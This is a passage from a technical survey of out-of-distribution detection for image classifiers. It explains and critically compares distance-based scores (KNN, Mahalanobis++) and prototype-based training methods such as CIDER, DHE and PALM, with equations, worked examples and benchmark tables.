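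On CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy training, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 38.0% for energy. On ImageNet the averages were 54.7% for KNN and 58.4% for energy, but KNN's lead came entirely from Textures, where its FPR95 was 10.9%, against 53.7% for energy. Energy did better on the other three test sets, which showed plants and scenes.

### What vector length does to distance

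Normalising feature vectors lowered KNN's FPR95 by 61 percentage points on an ImageNet network. Sun and colleagues attribute this to familiar images having longer feature vectors, which can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

For example, a familiar vector of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees to a stored training vector of the same length is 10 units away from it. An unfamiliar vector of length 4 at 75 degrees to the stored vector is 9.8 units away, so it looks slightly more familiar. Once all three vectors are scaled to length one, the distances are 1.00 and 1.22, and the familiar vector is closer.

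Familiar inputs do not always have longer vectors, however. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that on many public ImageNet models, photographs from NINCO tended to have longer vectors than ImageNet's own images. Short vectors came mostly from artificial inputs such as noise and plain colours. Müller and Hein suggest that the earlier finding resulted from simple networks and very long training. Normalisation can help in either case because it removes length from the comparison, but it also discards any information that length carried.

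Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others. If the features of a class were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. On SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, lengths varied widely both within and between classes, and short vectors scored as familiar whatever the image showed. The detector flagged all of the unfamiliar vectors when Müller and Hein doubled their lengths, and none when they halved them. It even accepted a vector of zeros, which a detector built on tight clusters around class means should reject.

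Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. They tested it on 44 ImageNet models, and these are some of the FPR95 values, averaged over five unfamiliar sets:

| Network | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 35.5% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
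| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 33.7% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary labels | 95.9% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 47.3% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of all 44 | 53.0% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers trained with augreg, a mix of image augmentation and regularisation. Their vector lengths already varied little, which is consistent with the explanation. The results also weaken the case that KNN is better because it avoids the Gaussian assumption, since the Gaussian method had the lower average once the vectors had equal length.

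Later work treats full normalisation as one option among several. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) adjusts the lengths of vectors, but not their directions, by a tunable amount chosen using only familiar images. This method beat fixed normalisation in most of the paper's tests. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on Mahalanobis++ by also using the variance of an image's distances to the class means, since a familiar image should be close to one mean and far from the rest.

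### Contrastive training

The scores so far do not change the feature space. Cross-entropy training arranges that space only enough for the last layer to separate the classes, so researchers turned to losses that act directly on the distances between embeddings.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, which uses no labels. It makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The encoder and a projection head turn each view into a vector u of length one. For view i, whose partner is j, the loss is

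L_i = −log [ exp(u_i·u_j/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(u_i·u_a/τ) ]

This is the softmax formula with cosine similarities in place of logits and the other view of the same image as the "correct class". The temperature τ, often between 0.1 and 0.5, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar views. Training pulls the two views of an image together and pushes all other images away, including other images of the same kind.

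Contrastive training produces useful distances even without labels. Sehwag and colleagues' method, SSD, trains a network with SimCLR's loss and scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 90.6%, the same as that of a network trained with labels and scored the same way. With the two datasets swapped, SSD's AUROC was 69.6%, compared with 55.3% for the labelled network.

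The supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, adds the labels. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) defines the positives P(i) of view i as the other view of the same image and all views of other images in its class. The loss averages over them:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(u_i·u_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(u_i·u_a/τ) ]

The loss now pulls the embeddings of two dogs together and pushes those of a dog and a truck apart. Let q_a be the share of the denominator that comes from view a. The derivative of the loss with respect to the similarity u_i·u_a is q_a/τ if view a is from another class and (q_a − 1/|P(i)|)/τ if it is a positive. The loss therefore pushes away views of other classes in proportion to their share, and pulls a positive closer only while its share is below 1/|P(i)|.

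Above that share, the loss pushes the positive away. *SINCERE* (2023) rewrites the loss to show that this happens because the denominator includes the other images of the same class. For a given pair of dog images, the remaining dog images count as competitors. The loss therefore evens out similarities within a class as well as raising them.

### SSD+, KNN+ and CSI

SSD+, the version of SSD that uses labels, trains the encoder with a variant of SupCon that averages the positives inside the logarithm, so a few very close positives can dominate. It then discards the projection head, normalises the penultimate features and computes a Mahalanobis distance. Sehwag and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to all the familiar data because more clusters made detection worse in the network's last block, although Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class.

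On the hardest of the four main tests, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, adding labels raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to 72.1%. A small classifier trained on the same features and scored by its softmax probabilities reached 78.3%, the figure used in the main comparison. Contrastive features therefore helped in this near-OOD test, but scoring them with the softmax classifier worked better than scoring them by distance.

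KNN+ applies the KNN score to a network trained with SupCon. It searches the penultimate features. Searching the projection head's output gave worse results on every ImageNet test set, probably because the head keeps less information. On CIFAR-10, KNN+ had an average FPR95 of 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for SSD+. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, KNN+ had an FPR95 of 38.8% and SSD+ 45.5%. A network trained with cross-entropy and scored with plain KNN averaged 29.2% on CIFAR-10, but it was trained for 100 epochs and the SupCon network for 500.

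The gap was wider on ImageNet, where KNN+ averaged 38.5% and SSD+ 63.2%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the Gaussian assumption, which they consider less plausible with 1,000 classes. The choice of clusters may matter as much. Müller and Hein tested SupCon-trained ResNet-50s with NINCO as the unfamiliar data. SSD+ had an FPR95 of 66% to 68% with 100 to 1,000 clusters found without labels, while KNN had 65.8% and Mahalanobis++ with the true class means had 59.6%.

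*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) trains the network to push an image away from heavily altered copies of itself, such as the same photograph rotated by 90 degrees, as well as from other images. A sideways car has the colours and textures of a car without their usual arrangement, so it serves as a synthetic near-OOD example. The network also learns to recognise which alteration it is seeing. CSI's score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the new image's vector, a quantity that KNN discards.

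CSI depends on choosing an alteration that makes an image unfamiliar. Rotation doesn't work for textures or satellite pictures, which have no right way up. CSI is also slow to train, and Sun and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet tests because training would have taken three months on eight graphics cards. On CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 24.2% with a ResNet-18 and 71.0% with a DenseNet, while KNN+ stayed close to 12% with both.

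### Why SupCon may leave classes too close

SupCon was designed for classification. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports an ImageNet accuracy of 78.7%, against 57.4% for an older contrastive loss in the same set-up. A classifier only needs enough space between classes to tell them apart, but a detector benefits from wider gaps if unfamiliar images tend to land between the known classes.

The derivative of the loss shows that the push between classes weakens as they separate. With ten equally common classes, a temperature of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9 within each class, views from other classes make up about 14% of the denominator if the similarity between classes is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. At a similarity of 0.2, or 78 degrees, they make up 0.8%. Further separation still lowers the loss, but by so little that training may stop well short of the widest spacing. *Tuned Contrastive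 Learning* (2023) identifies a related weakness, that the push from any single hard example of another class shrinks as the batch and the number of positives grow.

Pulling each class's features closer together may not improve detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that center loss, a penalty that draws features toward their class centre, makes detection worse.

SupCon also has no term for the position of a class as a whole, because it only compares images in the same batch. Sun and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CIDER, write that training with prototypes separates familiar from unfamiliar images more strongly than SupCon does. CIDER adds a loss that pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.

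## The case for training around one prototype per class: CIDER

CIDER (Compactness and Dispersion Regularized learning) compares images with class prototypes, whereas SupCon compares images with one another. Each class has one prototype, which is a unit vector. A compactness loss pulls every image toward the prototype of its class, and a dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Ming and colleagues argue that the method is good at detection because of the dispersion loss, which separates the classes further than is necessary for classifying familiar images.

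### The von Mises-Fisher model

An ordinary Gaussian does not describe embeddings of length one well. The usual substitute is the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution. It gives an embedding z from class c the density

p(z | c) = Z_d(κ) exp(κ μ_c·z)

Here μ_c is the class prototype, so μ_c·z is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that prototype. The density is highest at the prototype and falls off equally in every direction, whereas the Mahalanobis score allows for a different spread in each direction. The concentration κ sets how fast the density falls. At κ = 0 the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, and at large κ they cluster tightly around the prototype. Z_d(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1.

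If all classes are equally common and share one κ, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as its density divided by the sum of all the densities. The constant cancels, leaving

P(c | z) = exp(μ_c·z/τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j·z/τ), with τ = 1/κ

This is the softmax formula with cosine similarities as logits and a temperature τ, which CIDER sets to 0.1. An image with similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to the cat, dog and truck prototypes gets probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

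The constant cancels only because all classes share the same κ. SIREN, an earlier method for networks that locate and label objects in a picture, gives each class its own κ, as *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes. SIREN also has no dispersion loss.

### The compactness loss and ordinary training

The compactness loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct class, c(i), over N training images:

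L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·μ_{c(i)}/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j/τ) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss. An ordinary classifier computes the logit for class c as w_c·φ(x) + b_c, where w_c is a weight vector and b_c a constant. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that these weight vectors can be read as class prototypes. The compactness loss drops the constants, fixes the length of each prototype and embedding at one, and divides their dot product by τ. It also computes the prototypes by averaging embeddings instead of learning them by gradient descent.

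Face-recognition researchers had made most of these changes years earlier. In *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning*, Hasnat, Bohné and colleagues (2017) derived a classification loss from the same vMF model, with unit vectors and one shared κ. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) connects the vMF model to a softmax loss on normalised features, with κ as the scale factor. The compactness loss therefore differs less from ordinary training than the word "prototype" suggests.

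An ordinary network can reduce its loss on a correctly classified image by lengthening the feature vector, which widens the gaps between logits without changing the vector's direction. The compactness loss uses vectors of fixed length, so training can change only the angles.

The compactness loss also pushes images away from the wrong prototypes, because those appear in its denominator. This push weakens as the classes separate, as SupCon's push between classes does.

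### The dispersion loss

The dispersion loss involves only the C prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ) ]

For each prototype, the loss averages the exponentials of its scaled similarities to the other prototypes and takes the logarithm of that average. The exponential makes the nearest neighbour count most. If a prototype has a similarity of 0.5 to one other prototype and 0 to the remaining eight, the nearest one contributes 95% of the sum and has the same share of the weight in the gradient.

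The push in the dispersion loss does not fade as the prototypes move apart, unlike the push in the compactness loss. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to each similarity μ_i·μ_j is prototype j's share of the sum inside the logarithm, divided by τ. The shares add up to 1, so the total push on the similarities is 1/τ at any distance. It stops moving the prototypes only when the sphere has no room left or the compactness loss balances it.

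The full objective is

L = L_dis + λ_c L_comp

Ming and colleagues set λ_c to 2 so that the two terms would have similar values at the start of training. They found that detection was fairly stable for weights between 0.5 and 2.

### Updating the prototypes

Recomputing every class mean over the whole training set after each step would be slow. CIDER instead updates a prototype whenever it processes an image of that class:

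μ_c ← normalize(α μ_c + (1 − α) z)

The result is a moving average in which older images have less weight. The best α was 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. A batch contains two altered views of each of 512 images, or about 102 views per class for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100. By the end of a batch, the prototype from before the batch has a weight of about 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for CIFAR-100. With α at 0.5, the latest three views carry 87.5% of the weight, so during training a CIFAR-100 prototype is closer to an average of three views than to the centre of a class.

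The short memory also matters for the dispersion loss. This loss depends only on the prototypes, which are not learned parameters, so it can train the network only through the recent embeddings that make them up. Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes directly by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average FPR95 by 5.1 percentage points over three runs and made the results less stable.

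Each training step works as follows:

1. Make two randomly altered views of each image in the batch.
2. Pass each view through the encoder and a two-layer projection head, and divide the resulting 128 numbers by their length to get z.
3. Update the prototype of the view's class.
4. Compute both losses and adjust the encoder and the projection head.

Training takes 500 epochs (passes through the data). CIDER does not use the prototypes after training. Its default warning score is the KNN score, with k = 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for CIFAR-100, though values of k from 10 to 500 gave similar results. To label the images, Ming and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the normalised penultimate features. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.4%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training, so CIDER did not reduce accuracy on familiar images.

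### What happens to the angles

Ming and colleagues measured the dispersion and compactness of the resulting feature space on CIFAR-10 test images. Dispersion is the average cosine similarity between prototypes, and compactness is the average cosine similarity between each image and its class prototype, both converted to degrees. Later work, including *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), has adopted these measures.

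The last two columns below show a simple case in which an image of a fox lands exactly midway between the cat and dog prototypes. Its angle to each prototype is then half the angle between the two. Subtracting the typical angle between a familiar image and its own prototype gives the margin by which the fox stands out.

| Training loss | Angle between classes | Angle within classes | Fox to nearest prototype | Margin |
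|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 33.6° | 9.1° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 37.8° | 15.7° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 43.8° | 22.4° |

CIDER's margin is more than twice that of cross-entropy. About 10 of the 13 additional degrees come from spreading the classes apart and 3 from tightening them, which supports the emphasis on dispersion.

The comparison with cross-entropy is not entirely fair, because the cross-entropy networks for CIFAR-10 trained for 100 epochs and the contrastive ones for 500. Ordinary training also spreads the classes if it continues long enough. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect, known as neural collapse. After the network stops making errors on its training images, the features of each class shrink toward their mean, and the class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles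 to one another. SupCon and CIDER trained for the same number of epochs, so the 12-degree difference between them is better evidence for the dispersion loss.

CIDER comes fairly close to the widest spacing possible. The squared length of the sum of C unit vectors is C + C(C−1)·s, where s is the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. A squared length can't be negative, so s is at least −1/(C−1). For ten classes, this minimum is −0.11, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees, about 9 degrees wider than CIDER's spacing. With perfect spacing and the same compactness, the fox's margin would rise from 22.4 to 26.8 degrees. For 100 classes, the widest possible spacing is only 90.6 degrees.

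However, the average similarity can be ideal even when some classes are very close. If five prototypes pointed in one direction and the other five in the opposite direction, their sum would be zero and their average similarity would be the ideal −0.11, but the classes within each group would coincide. The dispersion loss discourages this arrangement because it penalizes close pairs most, but we can't tell from the reported average whether training avoided it.

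The angles also show that the vMF model does not literally describe the trained embeddings. A temperature τ of 0.1 corresponds to a concentration κ of 10. In 128 dimensions, a vMF distribution with that concentration is nearly uniform, and embeddings typically lie about 86 degrees from their prototype. An angle of 21.4 degrees would require a κ of about 900. The model is used to derive the loss, and τ controls how strongly the loss pulls rather than how tight the classes become. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection*, raise the general problem that detectors assume distributions that the learned features may not follow.

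### Which loss does the work

Ming and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with each loss alone and with both. The dispersion loss alone failed completely, with an average AUROC of 54.1% and a classification accuracy of 2.0%, because nothing in it gathers the images of a class. These are the AUROCs for the other two networks:

| Unfamiliar images | Compactness only | Both losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
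| LSUN | 85.75% | 96.33% | +10.58 |
| SVHN | 91.33% | 95.16% | +3.83 |
| Textures | 87.21% | 90.42% | +3.21 |
| iSUN | 84.45% | 82.98% | −1.47 |
| Places365 | 79.63% | 73.43% | −6.20 |
| Average | 85.67% | 87.67% | +2.00 |

The average gain comes entirely from LSUN. Over the other four sets, the average falls from 85.7% to 85.5%. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all show scenes, so subject matter does not explain why dispersion helps on LSUN and hurts on the other two. Results on Places365 varied by several points between training runs, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

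The experiment supports the claim that dispersion helps on some unfamiliar sets and may hurt on others, which is weaker than Ming and colleagues' conclusion that dispersion is "key to strong OOD detection". The benefit could be larger in FPR95, which depends on the least typical familiar images, but they report this comparison only in AUROC. Compactness alone did not improve on SupCon, whose average AUROC with the same KNN score was 86.1%.

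Making classes tighter may even hurt detection if nothing keeps them apart. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, adding center loss to a CIFAR-10 network reduced the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. The evidence is weak because the difference is small and part of the detector was trained on images from SVHN, one of the three test sets. Center loss also only pulls images toward their own class, while the compactness loss pushes them away from other classes as well.

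### Whether unfamiliar images land between classes

The argument for dispersion assumes that unfamiliar images lie between the known classes, as the fox does in the example. The measurements by Ming and colleagues offer a partial test. Their separability score is the difference between how far unfamiliar and familiar images lie from their nearest prototype. It averages 42.5 degrees for CIDER on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.9 for SupCon and 12.0 for cross-entropy. (The figure of about 30 degrees that they describe as the angle between familiar and unfamiliar data is this score for SupCon.)

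Adding the typical angle of a familiar image gives the approximate angle between unfamiliar images and their nearest prototype. For cross-entropy it is 37 degrees, close to the 34 degrees of a point midway between two classes. For CIDER it is 64 degrees, well beyond the midway point at 44. A position among several classes could explain the 64 degrees, but not the averages for LSUN and SVHN, which are about 70 and 73 degrees. The farthest position among the prototypes is equally close to all ten, at about 68 degrees from each. Many LSUN and SVHN images must therefore point partly in directions that no class uses. Ten prototypes span at most ten of the 128 dimensions, which leaves many such directions.

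Ben Ammar and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average feature vector of unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN. As training went on, this average became more nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Their score, NECO, therefore measures what fraction of a feature vector's length lies in the main directions of the familiar data. Some unfamiliar images could still be close to a class, however, because the finding describes only their average.

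Other evidence appears to support the original assumption. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, estimated how far an image's features would have to move before the classifier changed its answer. For a predicted class a and another class c, the estimate is

D(x, c) = |(w_a − w_c)·φ(x) + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

Familiar images tended to be farther from these boundaries than unfamiliar ones. Dividing the average distance by the features' distance from the mean of the training data improved the separation. A fox that falls between cat and dog would be near the boundaries, but so would an image perpendicular to every class, because its logits are similar for all classes. The finding shows that unfamiliar images tend to align poorly with any one class, but not that they lie between classes.

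The assumption is least secure for near-OOD images. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) plots embeddings in two dimensions and finds that near-OOD images often lie close to particular known classes, while far-OOD images are more separate. Such plots distort distances, but CIDER's angles show the same order. CIFAR-100 is the nearest of the five unfamiliar sets to the CIFAR-10 prototypes, at about 53 degrees on average. Some images could be much closer to a class than that, and the dispersion loss offers little help with them, because moving the cat prototype away does not change an image's angle to the dog prototype.

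### Fixing the prototypes before training

Since the widest spacing is known in advance, a network doesn't have to learn it. Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, construct it one class at a time, starting with two prototypes at +1 and −1 on a line. Each added class adds a dimension, and its prototype sits at 1 along that dimension. When the new class brings the total to k + 1, the construction shrinks the existing prototypes by a factor of √(1 − 1/k²) and moves them to −1/k along the new dimension. Every pair of prototypes then has a cosine similarity of exactly −1/k. Three prototypes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

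Kasarla and colleagues used these vectors as the fixed last layer of an ordinary classifier and trained the rest with cross-entropy, which tests spacing without CIDER's moving averages or contrastive training. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the energy score's AUROC rose from 73.9% to 85.4% on SVHN but only from 75.2% to 76.0% on Places365, where FPR95 became slightly worse. CIDER's loss comparison also showed a clear gain from wider spacing on SVHN and little or none on Places365. Kasarla and colleagues conclude that separation is most valuable for near-OOD images, but OpenOOD v1.5 classes both sets as far-OOD for CIFAR-100, so the experiment provides little evidence about near-OOD detection.

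Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the idea to CIDER. Their method, DHE, starts from the average embedding of each class and spreads these prototypes before the main training begins, using an "angular spread" loss:

L_as = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp((μ_i·μ_j + 1/(C−1))²/τ) ]

The squared term is zero when a pair has the ideal similarity of −1/(C−1), so the loss penalises pairs that are too close or too far apart. DHE then freezes the prototypes and trains the network with, in effect, only CIDER's compactness loss.

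On CIFAR-100, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.5%, against 48.9% for CIDER in the same comparison. Their AUROCs were much closer, at 87.8% and 87.4%. Ming and colleagues had reported a better FPR95 for CIDER, 46.9%, so DHE's FPR95 advantage may be nearer 3 points than 5. DHE's advantage in training time is clearer, at 50 seconds per epoch against 131 for CIDER. Zou and colleagues attribute this difference to CIDER's continual prototype updates.

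Zou and colleagues also offer a theory of why dispersion helps, in which the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. This theory is incomplete because the ratio depends only on familiar data. A single CIDER network trained on CIFAR-10 has a fixed ratio, but its FPR95 ranged from 3% on SVHN to 24% on Places365. The constant of proportionality must therefore depend on where the unfamiliar images land, which is still in dispute.

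Another theorem wrongly states that the sum of squared distances between prototypes reaches its maximum only when every pair has the ideal similarity. That sum equals C² minus the squared length of the prototypes' vector sum, so any arrangement whose prototypes sum to zero reaches the maximum, including the one with five prototypes at each pole. The error does not undermine the method, because the angular spread loss sets a target for each pair separately.

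Equal spacing is not always possible, because C classes need at least C − 1 dimensions. A 128-dimensional embedding can equally space the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not the 1,000 of ImageNet. Equal spacing also removes information about which classes are similar, since cat ends up as far from dog as from truck. Wider spacing is not always better for classification, either. *Keep your distance* (2025) compares several ways of spreading prototypes and finds that the smallest distance between them does not by itself predict accuracy.

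### Other uses of the single-prototype model

*Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) uses the model to derive a score as well as a training loss. If the classes are equally common, adding up their vMF densities gives

log p(z) = log Σ_c exp(μ_c·z/τ) + constant

The right-hand side is the energy score with cosine similarities as logits. The paper proves that its score, INK, equals this log-density up to a constant. If the prototypes sum to zero, so do the logits of any image. Training therefore cannot shift all the logits by the same amount, although it can with ordinary energy scores. However, the score is a true density only if the embeddings follow the assumed distribution, and CIDER's angles show that they can be far from it.

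*T2FNorm* (2024) questions whether a detector should use normalised embeddings. The method normalises features during training but computes the warning score from the unnormalised features, which preserves their length. In tests by Zou and colleagues, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 69.1%, well above CIDER's, so this change alone does not replace prototype training.

In *HYPO*, Bai, Ming and colleagues (2024) use the same geometry of compact classes and separated prototypes to help a network recognise known classes in new kinds of images, such as drawings when it has learned from photographs. They pull images of a class from different sources toward the same prototype, so that images of that class in an unfamiliar style also stay near it, and they prove a bound on the error in new settings. Detection instead requires unfamiliar classes to fall far from the prototypes.

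*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) extends the model from photographs to measurements over time, again with one prototype per class and a shared concentration. *MARVEL* notes that most earlier vMF classifiers give each class a single mean direction. When a class is varied, training then pulls quite different images, such as a close-up of a dog's face and a dog running across a field, toward the same point.

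## Several prototypes per class: PALM and its successors

In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue that using a single prototype per class loses variety within the class and makes familiar and unfamiliar images easier to confuse. Their method, PALM (Prototypical Learning with a Mixture of prototypes), gives each class six prototypes by default.

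Suppose close-ups of dogs' faces and photographs of running dogs form two groups of embeddings 60 degrees apart. A single prototype sits midway between them, 30 degrees from each, where there are no dog embeddings. Training then pulls both groups toward the prototype, and an unfamiliar image that lands near it becomes harder to tell from a dog. With a prototype in each group, every dog embedding has one nearby to move toward, and the space between the groups can stay empty.

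The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a large enough network can map all its training dogs to one point, and long ordinary training tends toward this. The argument therefore depends on whether new dogs also map to that point. Lu and colleagues found that with CIDER, some familiar CIFAR-100 images had almost no similarity to even their nearest prototype, while far fewer images had this problem with PALM. Part of that improvement is automatic, since adding prototypes tends to bring the nearest one closer.

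### The mixture model and its loss

PALM models each class as a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions, the bell curves on a sphere that CIDER uses singly. For an embedding z_i and a class c with K prototypes p_k^c, the density is

p(z_i | c) = Σ_k w_{i,k}^c Z_d(κ) exp(κ p_k^c·z_i)

The weight w_{i,k}^c states how strongly image i belongs to prototype k. As in CIDER, all the distributions share one concentration κ, so Z_d(κ) drops out of the class probabilities. The likelihood loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct class, c(i):

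L_MLE = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_{i,k}^{c(i)} exp(z_i·p_k^{c(i)}/τ) / Σ_c Σ_k w_{i,k}^c exp(z_i·p_k^c/τ) ]

With one prototype per class and every weight equal to 1, this is CIDER's compactness loss. The denominator uses weights between an image and the prototypes of every class, but the paper's assignment procedure defines them only for prototypes of the image's own class.

At PALM's temperature of 0.1, the nearest prototype dominates the loss. For example, a close-up of a dog might have a similarity of 0.8 to a "face" prototype and 0.2 to a "running" prototype, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The two terms in the numerator are then 0.9 × e⁸, or about 2,683, and 0.1 × e², or about 0.7. The loss therefore pulls the image almost entirely toward the "face" prototype, and nothing pulls close-ups and images of running dogs onto a common point.

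### Sharing out the images

The network has no labels for "close-up" or "running", so PALM has to work out the weights itself. If each image simply joined its nearest prototype, one prototype could attract the whole class and leave the others unused. PALM therefore requires all the prototypes of a class to receive equal total weight within each batch. Subject to that rule, it looks for weights that match images to similar prototypes, with a bonus for spreading each image's weight over several of them. The solution has the form

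W = diag(u) exp(PᵀZ/ε) diag(v)

where PᵀZ contains the similarities between prototypes and images, and ε, set to 0.05, controls how soft the assignment is. The vector u rescales the prototypes' rows and v rescales the images' columns. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds both by alternating between two corrections, one that equalises the prototypes' totals and one that equalises the images' totals.

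For example, take four dog images and two prototypes, A and B. Dividing the similarities in the table below by 0.05, exponentiating them and dropping a common factor gives

- A: 20.1, 20.1, 7.4, 1.0 (total 48.6)
- B: 1.0, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 (total 9.2)

The row correction divides each number by its prototype's total:

- A: 0.414, 0.414, 0.152, 0.021
- B: 0.109, 0.297, 0.297, 0.297

The column correction then makes each image's two weights add up to 1. For the third image, A's weight becomes 0.152/(0.152 + 0.297), or 34%. The last three columns show A's share of each image before balancing, after this one step, and after the three steps that PALM runs.

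| Image | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | No balancing | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 95% | 79% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 88% | 58% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 73% | 34% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 27% | 6% | 9% |
| A's total, in images | | | 2.83 | 1.78 | 1.98 |

Without balancing, A would get almost three of the four images. One balancing step overshoots slightly, and three steps bring A's total close to the target of two. The third image is more similar to A but is assigned mostly to B, because other images match A better and fill its quota.

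The quota assumes that the kinds are equally common, and PALM applies it to very few images at a time. A batch of 512 CIFAR-100 images contains about five from each class, fewer than the class's six prototypes. Even with two views of each image, a prototype gets fewer than two views per batch on average. If all of a class's images in a batch are close-ups, the quota still spreads them over all six prototypes.

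### Pruning and updating the prototypes

After the Sinkhorn steps, PALM keeps each image's five largest weights and sets the remaining one to zero. It then moves each prototype toward the images assigned to it:

p_k^c ← normalize(α p_k^c + (1 − α) Σ_i w_{i,k}^c z_i)

The sum is over the images of class c in the batch. This update uses the weights directly, whereas the likelihood loss multiplies them by exponentials that already make the contributions of distant prototypes negligible. Pruning therefore mainly affects where the prototypes move.

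The default α is 0.999, so the prototypes move slowly. If a prototype's weights in each batch add up to 1, its old position takes about 690 batches to lose half its influence, or about seven passes through CIFAR-100 in batches of 512. In CIDER, a single batch almost completely replaces a CIFAR-100 prototype. Lu and colleagues found that slower updates improved detection, and attribute this to more consistent assignments. If the prototypes moved quickly, an image could switch from one to another between batches, and the network's training target would keep changing.

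### The prototype contrastive loss

The likelihood loss has no term for how the prototypes lie relative to one another. PALM adds one that pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart:

L_contra = −(1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k log [ Σ_{k'≠k} exp(p_k^c·p_{k'}^c/τ_p) / Σ_{c'≠c} Σ_{k'} exp(p_k^c·p_{k'}^{c'}/τ_p) ]

Here C is the number of classes and τ_p is 0.5. The published notation is somewhat ambiguous about which prototypes belong in the denominator, and later papers interpret it in different ways. The total loss is L_MLE + λ L_contra, with λ set to 1.

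Pulling a class's prototypes together works against keeping all six distinct. The balanced assignment counteracts this by sending different images to different prototypes, but it can't separate prototypes that have already merged, because they receive identical weights.

The loss also has little influence on the network. Like CIDER's dispersion loss, it affects the network only through the current batch's contribution to the prototypes. The update rule multiplies that contribution by 1 − α, which is 0.001 in PALM and 0.5 for CIDER on CIFAR-100.

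Even so, Lu and colleagues report a sizeable benefit from the contrastive loss. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar sets was 33.8% without it and 28.0% with it. Intermediate values of λ fit the same pattern, with 33.0% at 0.1 and 27.7% at 0.5. However, PALM averaged 31.3% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so a 6-point difference between single runs is weak evidence. Drawing the initial prototypes from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one changed the result by 2.7 points, although Lu and colleagues regard that choice as unimportant.

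### The other ablations and the test-time score

Lu and colleagues report these results for PALM's other parts on CIFAR-100:

- One prototype per class did worst, and detection improved as the number increased.
- Soft assignment did better than hard assignment, which gives each image to a single prototype. They suggest that hard choices made early in training leave the network stuck in a poor arrangement.
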